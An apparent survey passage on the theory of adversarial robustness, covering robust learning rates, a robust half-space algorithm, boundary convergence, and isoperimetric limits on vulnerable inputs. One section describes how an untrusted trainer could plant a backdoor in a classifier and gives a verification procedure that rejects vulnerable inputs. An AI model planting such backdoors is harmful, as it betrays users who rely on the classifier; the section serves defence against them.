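The first method has an adversarial excess of order n^(−1/3), and the second has one of order n^(−3/8). Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that no method with an ordinary excess of order n^(−1/2) on every distribution in the class can guarantee a better adversarial rate than n^(−1/3).

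The conflict is small here because the two rates differ only by a factor of n^(1/24), which is 1.8 for a million examples and doesn't reach 10 until 10^24. Constants can easily hide a difference of this size. With every constant set to 1, ordinary excess and vulnerable mass add up to about 1.1% for both methods at a million examples.

Zhang, Peng and Yang also tested their method on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which contains 357 benign and 212 malignant cases. They used three measurements of cell nuclei and replaced each by its rank, scaled to [0, 1]. A perturbation of 0.08 in one feature therefore moves a case past about 8% of the others. They trained five methods on 80% of the cases, for attacks of radius 0.08, and tested them on the rest at 17 radii from 0 to 0.08. They repeated this for 100 random splits.

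| Method | Average test error |
|---|---|
| Local polynomials with robust selection | 6.35% |
| Neural network, standard adversarial training | 6.79% |
| Neural network, TRADES | 7.01% |
| Nearest neighbours after adversarial pruning | 8.92% |
| Robust 1-nearest-neighbour rule | 9.61% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes the boundary error separately. The standard errors are about 0.2 percentage points. The lead over the nearest-neighbour methods is clear, but the lead over standard adversarial training is only half a case in a test set of 114. The experiment also uses just three features, so it avoids the main weakness of local polynomials, the exponential growth in the number of boxes with the dimension.

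### An efficient algorithm for half-spaces

Learning in many dimensions requires stronger assumptions. Lange and Vasilyan assume that the data is log-concave, that its coordinates are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, and that its tails in every direction fall at least as fast as those of some normal distribution. The labels, now −1 and 1, can be arbitrary. Let opt be the error of the best half-space. Lange and Vasilyan seek a classifier whose error is close to opt and whose vulnerable mass is close to that of a half-space. For such data, a half-space's vulnerable mass is at most a constant times r.

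If a learner output a half-space, the classifier would automatically be robust. But for this family of distributions, no known algorithm finds a nearly optimal half-space in time less than exponential in d. Lange and Vasilyan instead modify a faster method, which fits a polynomial to the labels and predicts the polynomial's sign, so that the resulting classifier is robust as well as accurate.

They replace the attacker with random noise, which is easier to control. The noise sensitivity of f at x is the probability that f(x + 10rz) ≠ f(x), where z is a standard normal vector. An input is isolated if this probability is above about 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the step.

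The algorithm uses constrained regression to find a polynomial p whose degree is of order log²(1/ε)/ε², where ε is the target accuracy. It minimizes the sum of |p(x) − y| over the training examples (x, y) while keeping the average noise sensitivity at most 100r + ε and a measure of the share of isolated inputs at most ε. Both constraints use versions of these quantities that are convex in the coefficients of p, so convex optimization can find the minimum.

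The constraints reduce accuracy only slightly. The best half-space has an average noise sensitivity of at most 60r. It also has no isolated inputs, because at least half of all noise vectors do not push an input towards the boundary. Some polynomial of the permitted degree approximates this half-space well enough to satisfy both constraints.

**Partition and rounding.** Predicting the sign of p(x) − t, for a threshold t, turns p into a classifier. If t is random in [−1, 1], the error, the noise sensitivity and the share of isolated inputs are all small on average, but there may be no single t that makes all three small. For each t, these three quantities are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of such points is also a weighted average of at most four of them, so four thresholds with suitable weights give the same averages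 as the random t.

The algorithm then excludes a few directions that would bias the split, picks a random direction from the rest, and cuts the space into four slabs perpendicular to it. Each slab uses a different threshold and has a probability that matches that threshold's weight. In high dimensions, the projection of a large set of inputs onto a random direction is usually close to normal, so the share of a threshold's errors that fall in its slab is also close to its weight. The three cuts add only a multiple of r to the vulnerable mass, whereas a separate slab for each of the roughly 1/ε² thresholds that the algorithm samples could add a multiple of r/ε².

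**Local correction.** Let g be the rounded classifier in one slab. The corrected classifier h estimates g's noise sensitivity at each input and reverses g's prediction if the estimate exceeds 0.8. Only isolated inputs change class, so the error rises by at most O(ε). Randomized smoothing, a common way to certify neural networks, is closely related to this method.

The correction makes h constant within distance r of every x at which g has noise sensitivity at most 0.1. For any such x and any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, the noisy copies of x and x′ follow normal distributions with standard deviation 10r and centres at most r apart. The probabilities of any event under these two distributions differ by at most r/(20r) = 0.05, so g gives a noisy copy of x′ a class other than g(x) with probability at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15.

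- If g(x′) = g(x), the noise sensitivity at x′ is at most 0.15, and h keeps the prediction g(x).
- If g(x′) ≠ g(x), the noise sensitivity at x′ is at least 0.85, and h reverses the prediction to g(x).

Either way h(x′) = g(x). The thresholds leave room for a small error in estimating the noise sensitivity.

### What the algorithm guarantees

Lange and Vasilyan prove that if ε ≥ d^(−1/7), then with high probability the final classifier has error at most opt + O(ε) and vulnerable mass O(r + ε). The running time and number of examples are polynomial in d^(log²(1/ε)/ε²). Apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent, this matches a known lower bound for learning half-spaces with algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages.

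The proved bound on the vulnerable mass includes ε, although an informal version of the theorem gives the mass as O(r). For fixed ε, the bound does not tend to zero as r does, so guaranteeing a small vulnerable mass requires a small ε and a correspondingly long running time.

The constants are also large. The rounding step guarantees an average noise sensitivity of 200r + O(ε), and by Markov's inequality the share of inputs with noise sensitivity above 0.1 is at most ten times the average. (The paper has 10/9 instead of 10, a slip that affects only the constant.) The resulting bound of about 2,000r exceeds 1 when r is above 0.0005. By comparison, a half-space under normally distributed data has a vulnerable mass of at most 0.8r.

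The condition ε ≥ d^(−1/7) comes from the random projection and excludes most practical cases. With 784 dimensions, ε must be at least 0.39. For ε = 0.1, the theorem requires at least ten million dimensions and a polynomial of degree in the hundreds. The result shows that robustness need not make learning half-spaces much slower, but nobody could run the algorithm at these sizes.

### Checking a classifier from an untrusted trainer

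A company that trains a classifier for someone else could plant a backdoor, a hidden way to change predictions with small perturbations. Lange and Vasilyan cite a result that no efficient test can detect every such backdoor in a general model. Their own classifiers have a fixed form, which makes a test possible.

The trainer hands over the classifier together with the coefficients of p, the four thresholds, the direction and the three cuts. For an input x, the verifier

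1. rebuilds the classifier from these numbers and rejects if the result differs from what the trainer supplied;
2. rejects if the noise sensitivity at x is above 0.1 − ε for the threshold in x's slab;
3. rejects if x is within r of a cut;
4. accepts otherwise.

The verifier rejects every vulnerable input, even if the trainer is dishonest, so each acceptance is a pointwise certificate. If the trainer ran the algorithm correctly, the verifier accepts all but an O(r + ε) fraction of inputs. The user must still trust the trainer about accuracy, because the verifier doesn't use labels.

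This version needs a deterministic way to estimate noise sensitivity. One exists if P = BPP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that randomness does not let algorithms solve more yes-or-no problems in polynomial time. Without assuming the conjecture, the user can build the classifier from the trainer's numbers and random noise samples that the user draws. The guarantee then fails with a small probability δ.

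The assumption of log-concave data affects only how often the verifier accepts. The proof that accepted inputs are safe applies to every point of R^d.

### How far robust boundaries move

An optimal robust classifier at radius r has the lowest robust error at that radius. Its boundary can differ from the Bayes classifier's, but the two boundaries should converge as r shrinks. Earlier results showed that the volume of the region where the classifiers disagree tends to zero, but they do not rule out thin spikes that reach far from the Bayes boundary.

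Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, rule out such spikes when the densities p_0 and p_1 of the two labels are continuous and bounded, and their difference has a nonzero gradient wherever they are equal. They prove that under these conditions, the Hausdorff distance between the optimal robust region and the Bayes region tends to zero on any compact set. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from a point of either region to the other region.

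The main step shows that the region A where the robust classifier predicts 1 stays away from places where label 0 is clearly more likely. Suppose that p_0 − p_1 > δ > 0 on a ball of radius 2R, and let B be the ball of radius R with the same centre. Changing the prediction to 0 on A ∩ B lowers the ordinary error by at least δ times the volume of A ∩ B. It also creates new decision boundary along the surface of B, which adds at most a multiple of rR^(d−1) to the robust error. Since A is optimal, the decrease cannot exceed the increase, so the volume of A ∩ B is at most of order r.

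This bound can be improved repeatedly. We divide the outer half of B into about R/(4r) rings of width 2r, so at least one ring contains a volume of A of order r² or less. We then repeat the argument with a sphere inside that ring. The sphere creates new boundary only where it passes through A, so the mass near this new boundary is of order r², and so is the new bound on the volume of A. After d such repetitions the bound is of order r^(d+1), and it also covers the points within r of A. If A had a point in the remaining small ball, the points within r of it would fill a volume of order r^d, which exceeds the bound when r is small enough. For such r, A therefore has no points in the small ball.

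The argument gives a distance of order r^(1/(d+2)), which is almost uninformative in high dimensions. For d = 784 and r = 0.001, the distance is 0.99, ignoring constant factors. Morris and Murray expected the true order to be r.

In October 2026, Morris and colleagues proved this for smooth boundaries. They assume that |p_0 − p_1| grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. On any compact set, the distance between the optimal robust region and the Bayes region is then

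- at most of order r if the direction of the Bayes boundary changes at a bounded rate, and
- at most of order √r if the boundary is only Lipschitz, which allows corners.

The exponents do not depend on the dimension, and the constants typically grow polynomially with it. The bounds hold for every norm, although the norm affects which boundaries count as smooth. For example, if the attacker can change every coordinate by up to r, the boundary of a cube with sides parallel to the axes counts as smooth.

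A rough calculation explains the √r at corners. Cutting off a corner at scale s reduces the boundary's area by order s^(d−1), which lowers the robust error by about r·s^(d−1). It also misclassifies a region of volume of order s^d where |p_0 − p_1| is about s, which raises the error by about s^(d+1). These two effects balance when s is about √r.

For a smooth boundary, the shift can be of order r. Suppose the data is uniform near the unit circle in the plane, and the probability of label 1 is 1/2 − t at signed distance t outside the circle. The Bayes region for label 1 is the unit disc. Among discs with the same centre, the one with the lowest robust error has radius about 1 − r/2, or 0.995 at r = 0.01. It is smaller than the unit disc because shrinking the disc shortens its boundary.

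This shift reduces ordinary accuracy very little. The two classifiers disagree only in a strip of width of order r, where the two labels are almost equally likely, so the ordinary excess inside the compact set is of order r². At corners, the same reasoning gives an excess of at most order r.

These results are consistent with the trade-off that Zhang, Peng and Yang found. Morris and colleagues fix one distribution and let r shrink, and their constants depend on that distribution. In Zhang, Peng and Yang's worst case, the distribution changes with r, and the dips in η become narrower and more numerous as r shrinks.

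Morris and colleagues also extend their bounds to classifiers that minimize robust error on a finite sample. The sample must contain at least on the order of r^(−Cd) examples, where C is a constant between 3/2 and 3. With C = 2 and r = 0.1, that is a million examples in three dimensions and 10^1568 in 784 dimensions.

### Images and text

Image data violates most of these assumptions. The density condition of Zhang, Peng and Yang requires every part of the cube to have a similar share of the data, including the parts where images look like random static, but real images are much more concentrated. Many also contain exactly black pixels, and a distribution with a density gives such images probability zero.

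The theory does not cover data whose classes are far apart, such as the image datasets that Yang and colleagues measured. In such data, the labels are nearly certain and the margin condition is easy to satisfy. But the theory assumes that the data fills a cube completely, and on that cube a continuous η must pass through 1/2 to get from near 0 to near 1. The lower bound on the loss from an attack therefore does not apply to separated data, and a learner may do better on such data than the minimax rate suggests.

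Even if the conditions held, the rate would be of little use for images. With α = 1 and smoothness 1 in all 784 coordinates, reducing the sampling term to 0.1 would take about 10^393 examples.

Log-concavity fails for photographs too. At the midpoint of two inputs, a log-concave density is at least as high as the lower of its values at the two. The pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs would have to be at least as likely as one of them, but it looks like a double exposure, which is less likely than either. Rescaling to uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 is impossible if some pixel is black in every image, and where it is possible, it turns the attacker's ball into an ellipsoid.

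Text has no density, because there are only countably many strings, and the points a model maps them to in R^d form a set of zero volume. The smoothness of η between those points is irrelevant to an attacker who has to submit actual text. The convergence results for robust boundaries also do not apply, since they assume continuous densities.

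## Why some mass must lie near the boundary

For some data distributions, every decision boundary that puts half of the data in each of two classes has a lot of data near it, so no training method can reduce the vulnerable mass of such a classifier below a certain level. Isoperimetric inequalities give that level exactly for normally distributed data and approximately for several other distributions.

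### Isoperimetric inequalities

The oldest isoperimetric inequality is about the plane. Among all regions with a given area, a disc has the shortest perimeter. A disc also grows least when thickened. Let S be a region of area a, and let S_r be the set of all points within distance r of S. Then

area(S_r) ≥ a + 2r√(πa) + πr²,

with equality for discs. A disc of area 1 gains 3.54r + πr², while a unit square gains 4r + πr². The inequality uses only the area of S, so it also holds for a region made of thousands of scattered fragments.

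For a classifier, the data measure μ takes the place of area. If S is the region of one class, the inputs in S_r but outside S are vulnerable. A lower bound on μ(S_r) in terms of μ(S) therefore gives a lower bound on the vulnerable mass, whatever the shape of the boundary.

### The Gaussian inequality

Suppose the data is standard normal in R^d and μ(S) = p. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, for Euclidean distance,

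μ(S_r) ≥ Φ(Φ^(−1)(p) + r),

where Φ^(−1)(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The half-space x₁ ≤ Φ^(−1)(p) has probability p, and thickening it by r moves its edge to Φ^(−1)(p) + r. It therefore attains equality, and no set of the same probability grows less. Latała, in *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*, credits the result to Borell and, independently, to Sudakov and Tsirelson.

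A half-space has little data near its boundary because it has a single edge. In one dimension, the half-line x ≤ 0 holds half of the data and has one endpoint, where the density is 0.40. The interval from −0.67 to 0.67 also holds half, but it has two endpoints, each with density 0.32. In high dimensions, a ball around the origin that holds half of the data also has more data near its boundary than a half-space does. The lengths of normally distributed inputs have a standard deviation of only about 0.71, so about 84% of inputs are within distance 1 of the ball's surface, compared with 68% for a hyperplane through the origin.

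Ehrhard's symmetrization generalizes this comparison. It slices the space into parallel lines and replaces the part of the set on each line with a half-line of the same normal probability, with all the half-lines pointing the same way. This lowers the set's Gaussian surface area without changing its probability, as *Approximation and relaxation of perimeter in the Wiener space* (2011) explains. According to *On the existence of extremals for Moser type inequalities in Gauss space* (2020), half-spaces are the only sets with the smallest possible Gaussian surface area for their probability.

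Latała derives the isoperimetric inequality from another result of Ehrhard's. Let λA + (1 − λ)B be the set of all points λa + (1 − λ)b with a in A and b in B, where 0 < λ < 1. Ehrhard's inequality is

Φ^(−1)(μ(λA + (1 − λ)B)) ≥ λΦ^(−1)(μ(A)) + (1 − λ)Φ^(−1)(μ(B)).

*Discrepancy Theory* (2026) states it for all measurable sets, but here B only needs to be a ball.

1. Write S_r as λ(S/λ) + (1 − λ)B, where S/λ is S magnified by 1/λ and B is the ball of radius R = r/(1 − λ) around the origin.
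2. Let λ tend to 1. The magnification disappears, so the probability of S/λ tends to p.
3. Meanwhile R tends to infinity. The probability outside B falls roughly like e^(−R²/2), so Φ^(−1)(μ(B)) is close to R, and (1 − λ)Φ^(−1)(μ(B)) tends to r.
4. In the limit, Φ^(−1)(μ(S_r)) ≥ Φ^(−1)(p) + r. ∎

### The least possible vulnerable mass

Suppose a two-class classifier predicts class 1 with probability p, and let a = Φ^(−1)(p). Applying the inequality to both class regions and adding the two gains gives

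μ(V_r) ≥ Φ(a + r) − Φ(a − r).

The right-hand side is the vulnerable mass of a classifier with a single flat boundary at distance |a| from the origin. If the two predicted classes are equally likely, a = 0 and the bound is 2Φ(r) − 1, or 68% at r = 1. In dimension 784, a typical input has norm 28, so a perturbation of norm 1 is less than 4% of its length. For every classifier whose two predicted classes are equally likely, a perturbation of that size can change the prediction on more than two thirds of inputs.

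With k equally likely classes, the same argument applies to the complement of each class region, which has probability 1 − 1/k. The k gains add up to

μ(V_r) ≥ k · [Φ(Φ^(−1)(1 − 1/k) + r) − (1 − 1/k)].

| Equally likely classes | Vulnerable mass at r = 0.1, at least | At r = 1, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0% | 68% |
| 10 | 16% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 98% |

The bound is weaker when the classes have unequal probabilities. If one of two classes has probability 1%, the bound at r = 1 is 9.2%. For a constant classifier, it is zero.

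The inequality also applies to the set E of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. An input x′ counts as an error here if its prediction differs from the correct label of x′ itself, which is the definition that Diochnos and colleagues recommend. If E has probability 1%, then Φ^(−1)(0.01) = −2.33, so at least half of all inputs are within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% are within 4.65. These distances grow only slowly as accuracy improves. With one error in a million inputs, at least half of all inputs are still within 4.75 of an error.

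Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, show that a rougher property than the exact inequality is enough. They call a space concentrated if nearly all of the data is close to any set that holds at least half of it. Suppose that more than 99% of the data is within b of any such set, and that E has probability 1%. If more than half of the data were farther than b from E, then E would be among the less than 1% of the data that is not within b of that half, which contradicts its probability of 1%. So at least half of the data is within b of E, and applying concentration to that half shows that more than 99% of the data is within 2b of E.

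This argument applies to many spaces where nobody knows which sets grow least. For example, if an input consists of n independent parts, an attacker can usually reach an error by changing on the order of √n of them.

### The radius relative to the size of the data

These lower bounds are consistent with the earlier result that a half-space has vulnerable mass at most 0.8r in every dimension, since a hyperplane through the origin has vulnerable mass exactly 2Φ(r) − 1. Neither result depends on the dimension, but the typical length of an input does, growing as about √d. A perturbation of size 1 is always one standard deviation in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, but it is about half of a typical input's length when d = 4, 3.6% when d = 784 and 0.26% when d = 150,528.

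If we rescale the data so that a typical input has length 1, each coordinate has standard deviation 1/√d. The radius at which 68% of inputs are vulnerable then shrinks to 1/√d, and the half-space's upper bound becomes 0.8r√d. The claim that small perturbations fool every classifier therefore depends on what we compare r with.

Real data also varies more in some directions than in others. For normal data whose largest standard deviation in any direction is σ, the lower bound for two equally likely classes is 2Φ(r/σ) − 1. A hyperplane through the mean, perpendicular to the direction of largest variance, attains this bound. Suppose the total variance in 784 dimensions is still 784, but a quarter of it lies in one direction. Then σ = 14, and the bound at r = 1 falls from 68% to 5.7%, although the root-mean-square length of the inputs is unchanged.

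### Concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied inputs that lie on two concentric spheres in R^n with radii 1 and 1.3. Each sphere has probability 1/2, the inputs are uniform on it, and the correct label identifies the sphere. They prove that if a classifier misclassifies a fraction q < 1/2 of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order

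Φ^(−1)(1 − q)/√n.

Caps, the pieces that a plane cuts off a sphere, are the sets on the sphere that grow least. Each coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap covering 1% of the sphere begins 2.33/√n from the equator. For n = 500, this distance is 0.10, a third of the gap between the spheres.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million random test points, but an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the formula gives 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. They also measured three architectures at different stages of training and found average distances close to the formula's values, so these networks were about as robust as possible for their error rates.

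The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors. A rule that compares the input's length with 1.15 makes none, and in every dimension it has no vulnerable inputs at radii below 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues found that a network with quadratic units learned a perfect rule when given unlimited training data. Such a rule predicts the two classes with equal probability, but the Gaussian lower bound does not apply because no data lies between the spheres.

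### The cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, consider images whose n pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For a subset S of the cube [0, 1]^n and Euclidean distance, they prove that

vol(S_r) ≥ Φ(Φ^(−1)(vol(S)) + r√(2π)).

This follows from the Gaussian inequality. Applying Φ to every coordinate turns standard normal data into uniform data on the cube. Since the slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), this map shrinks all distances by at least a factor of √(2π). Two normal points within r√(2π) of each other therefore end up within r of each other in the cube.

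For data uniform on the unit cube and two equally likely classes, the vulnerable mass is at least 2Φ(r√(2π)) − 1, which is about 2r for small r. A classifier that cuts the cube in half at x₁ = 1/2 has vulnerable mass exactly 2r for r ≤ 1/2, so the bound is nearly tight for small r.

The main theorem allows other data distributions. It assumes that

- the inputs with correct label c have a density on the cube, with largest value U; and
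- the classifier assigns class c to at most half of the cube's volume.

Then the robust error on inputs of class c is at least

1 − U · e^(−πr²)/(2πr).

Shafahi and colleagues print e^(−2πr²), but their inequality for the cube gives only e^(−πr²). If the class is uniform on the cube, U = 1 and the bound at r = 1 is 99.3%. In 784 dimensions, that distance is 1/28 of the cube's diagonal.

They also prove that an attacker who may change at most m pixels by any amount succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2U·e^(−m²/n). For U = 1 and n = 784, changing 60 pixels is enough for a 98% chance of success.

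These bounds are informative only if U is small enough. Suppose class c is uniform on the smaller cube where every pixel is between 0 and 1/2. Its density there is 2^784, about 10^236, so the bound for Euclidean changes is below zero, and therefore uninformative, until r reaches 13.1. Robustness is possible for this class. If a classifier assigns c to images with average brightness below 1/2, the region assigned to c fills half of the full cube, and nearly all inputs of the class are about 7 away from its boundary.

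### Smooth generative models

A generative model turns random numbers into images. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that every image is g(z), where z is standard normal in R^d and g is a fixed function. The dimension d can be much smaller than the number of pixels. They also assume a smoothness condition,

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖₂) for all z and z′,

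where ω is an increasing, invertible function and the norm on images is arbitrary. If g stretches distances by at most a factor L, one can take ω(t) = Lt.

Let a_i be Φ^(−1) of the probability that the classifier predicts a class other than i. Fawzi and colleagues prove that

μ(V_r) ≥ Σ_i [Φ(a_i + ω^(−1)(r)) − Φ(a_i)].

If no class has probability above 1/2, this probability is at least 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−ω^(−1)(r)²/2). The proof applies the Gaussian inequality to the values of z that produce each class, and the smoothness condition then limits how far the image moves. The attack needs only images that g can generate.

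When ω(t) = Lt, at least 83% of images are vulnerable at r = 2L. If we scale the images to have the same average norm as z, their average norm is at least √(d − 1), so the perturbation is small relative to the images when L is much smaller than √d. For normal data with unequal variances, g is linear and L is the largest standard deviation σ, which gives the earlier bound with r/σ.

Fawzi and colleagues trained generative models with d = 100 on two image datasets, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They compared the theoretical limit with attacks on trained classifiers. The next table shows the perturbation needed to change the prediction for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the average image norm.

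| Dataset | Theoretical limit for any classifier | Measured, generated images only | Measured, any perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 36% | 3.1–3.3% | 0.4–1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.5–0.8% | 0.02–0.2% |

The limits are estimates, because Fawzi and colleagues measured the smoothness of g from samples. But the classifiers' robustness is at most a tenth of these limits. The theorem shows that some vulnerability is unavoidable under this model, but it does not explain most of the vulnerability the attacks found.

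The result also limits which generative models are plausible. The theorem applies to human judgments as well, so if human vision is robust to small perturbations, a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional z cannot describe natural images.

### Random convolutional networks

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) applies isoperimetry to random weights instead of random data. The input x has n positions with d channels each, and the prediction is the sign of the network's output f(x). Daniely assumes that d is even, that the first layer is convolutional, and that rotating its random weights leaves their distribution unchanged. The later layers can have any width and depth, but they must be independent of the first, and every activation function must be odd, meaning s(−t) = −s(t).

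For every fixed x and every τ > 0, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32) over the choice of network. Either f(x) = 0, or the sign of f changes somewhere within distance

τ · ‖x‖_sp/√(d − 2)

of x. Here ‖x‖_sp is the spectral norm of the d-by-n matrix whose columns are the positions, and it is at most the length of x.

The proof applies the same rotation to every position of x. Rotation does not change the distribution of the weights, so a fixed input to a random network behaves like a randomly rotated input to a fixed network. Since f is odd, and x → −x is a rotation in even dimensions, f has the same sign on at most half of the rotated inputs. An isoperimetric inequality for the group of rotations then implies that nearly all rotated inputs are close to a point where f changes sign.

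A second theorem covers ReLU networks of constant depth with independent normal weights in every layer. It requires d and the number of channels in each layer to grow faster than log(nd), and its probability bound is weaker.

A fully connected network corresponds to n = 1. With τ = 12, the probability is 97.8%, and the radius is 3.1% of the input's length for d = 150,528 but 43% for d = 784. A colour photograph has only three channels per position, so the theorem gives no useful radius for a convolutional network that takes one directly as input. The result applies to untrained networks, and the proof does not show how to find the perturbation.

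### Trained networks and the half-space bound

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) compared trained networks with the Gaussian bound. They could not describe the distribution of natural images mathematically, so they took one image and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution, to which the isoperimetric inequality applies.

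If the classifier errs on a fraction q < 1/2 of the noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ^(−1)(q), with equality if the errors form a half-space. For q = 1% and σ = 0.1, this bound is 0.23. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the noise moves an image by about 5.54, more than 20 times as far.

Ford and colleagues tested five models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Some models were trained normally, some on noisy images, and one adversarially. For each test image, they attacked 1,000 noisy copies, and the median distances they found to an error were close to the bound. An attack may miss the nearest error, so the true distances could be shorter and the models further from optimal.

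The inequality limits the distance from noisy copies to errors, but not the distance from the original image to errors. For example, if the errors were all the points more than 5.7 from the original, about 1% of noisy copies would be errors, and most of the others would be much closer to an error than the original is.

For original images, the half-space is therefore only a model. Ford and colleagues found that most test images roughly fit it, although the adversarially trained network's errors tended to be farther away than predicted. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the half-space formula predicted an error at distance 0.246. One attack found an error at 0.189, and another, which could aim for any wrong class, found one at 0.024.

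An adversarially trained network for MNIST digits did not fit the pattern either. It was more robust to small perturbations than an ordinary network, but its accuracy under noise with σ = 0.3 was 78%, compared with 97% for the ordinary network.

### Inevitability on real data

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) concludes from the cube theorem that, as the number of pixels grows, adversarial examples always exist even for arbitrarily small mean square changes. This is correct if U stays bounded as n grows, which is a very strong assumption. If a class uses only half of each pixel's range, U is at least 2^n. In high dimensions, the theorem then does not guarantee an adversarial example until the root-mean-square change per pixel reaches 0.47, almost half the full range.

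Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the norm. They also show that extra pixels alone do not make a problem harder. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST image with a b-by-b block of identical pixels multiplies both the image's norm and the perturbation needed to fool every classifier by b.

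*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves a theorem that counts all possible images equally, so it needs no assumptions about natural images. For 28 by 28 greyscale images, if a class contains at most half of all possible images, changing 44 pixels is enough to move about 98% of its images into another class. The theorem also applies to human labels. But almost all possible images look like random static, so the theorem does not imply that 98% of handwritten digits are vulnerable.

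Where a lower bound on vulnerable mass applies, it also counts changes in prediction that match a change in the correct label. Suppose the data is standard normal and the correct label is the sign of x₁. A classifier less vulnerable than the perfect one must predict one class less often than the other, so it is wrong on some inputs.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robust image classification is impossible. Such a proof would require real images to be concentrated, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether they are. Gilmer and colleagues give evidence that MNIST is much less concentrated than a sphere. They constructed a half-space that contains 1% of the digits but lies an average distance of 6.59 from the dataset. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance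 to its errors was only 1.3, which is closer than any theorem based on the error rate alone could explain.

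## Data that occupies little of the input space

The isoperimetric lower bounds on vulnerable mass apply to data that fills its space fairly evenly, such as normally distributed inputs or a class with a bounded density on the cube. Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the bounds can be so weak for such data that they are uninformative.

### Localized distributions

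In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) ask what a data distribution must look like if a robust classifier exists. They scale the inputs to fit in the unit ball of R^n, measure perturbations by Euclidean length, and assume that every input is at least a distance r from the edge of the ball.

A distribution is (C, a, δ)-localized if some set S has probability at least 1 − δ but volume at most C·e^(−na). Pal and colleagues call such distributions "concentrated", but in isoperimetry that word means nearly the opposite, that the data is so spread out that most of it is close to every large set. *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, the 2026 study that drew on the cube theorem, uses "localized" to avoid confusion.

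*Theorem.* If a classifier has robust error at most δ at radius r, then the input distribution of at least one class is (C, r, δ)-localized, where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. If the K classes are equally common, the input distribution of every class is (C_max, r, Kδ)-localized, where C_max is the volume of the largest region assigned to any class.

*Proof of the first statement.*

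1. The robust error is a weighted average over the classes, so some class has robust error at most δ. Let A be the region assigned to it, and let A⁻ be the set of points whose whole surrounding ball of radius r lies in A. An input of this class withstands the attack only if it is in A⁻, so A⁻ holds at least 1 − δ of the class.
2. Thickening A⁻ by r gives a set that is still inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which bounds the volume of a thickened set from below, then gives Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(A⁻)^(1/n) + r·Vol(B)^(1/n), where B is the unit ball.
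3. Since A lies in B, we can replace Vol(B) by the smaller number Vol(A). This gives Vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − r)^n · Vol(A) ≤ e^(−nr) · Vol(A). ∎

For example, dividing 28-by-28 greyscale images by 28 puts them in the unit ball, and a change of length 1.5 becomes r = 0.054. At this radius, the robust part of a class region fills less than 10^(−18) of the region.

That number is less restrictive than it looks, because in high dimensions most sets have tiny volumes. A ball of radius 0.95 fills only about 3 × 10^(−18) of the unit ball in R^784. The assumption that inputs stay at least r from the edge already puts all the data in a ball of radius 1 − r, so every class is localized with C = Vol(B) whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem improves only the constant C, by at most a factor of K when the classes are equally common, because the largest region fills at least 1/K of the ball.

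Localization matters more for its effect on the lower bounds. If a class has probability 1 − δ on a set of volume C·e^(−na), its density must be at least (1 − δ)e^(na)/C somewhere in that set. At densities this high, the cube bound of Shafahi and colleagues may be negative at every radius of interest.

### Why separation is enough

Localization cannot guarantee robustness, because all the classes might occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore define a distribution as (r, δ, γ)-strongly localized if each class k has a set S_k such that

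- inputs of class k fall in S_k with probability at least 1 − δ, and
- inputs of class k fall within 2r of the other classes' sets with probability at most γ.

They prove that some classifier then has robust error at most δ + γ at radius r. This classifier predicts class k at points that are within r of S_k but not within r of any other class's set, and it predicts class 1 everywhere else. The proof adapts the argument for the nearest-core classifier to allow for overlapping classes. If x is in S_k and more than 2r from all the other sets, the classifier predicts class k at every x′ within r of x. At most δ + γ of class k's probability mass violates these conditions.

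This proof works for two classes of any volume if they are far enough apart. The positive result therefore depends on separation, and small volume explains only why the lower bounds fail.

The classes may even cross. Take the cube [−1, 1]^n, with class 1 uniform on the slab |x₁| ≤ 0.005 and class 2 uniform on the slab |x₂| ≤ 0.005. An input of class 1 is within 2r of the other slab with probability 0.005 + 2r, so at r = 0.01 some classifier has robust error at most 2.5%, in every dimension. (This is an example from the paper with a number filled in.)

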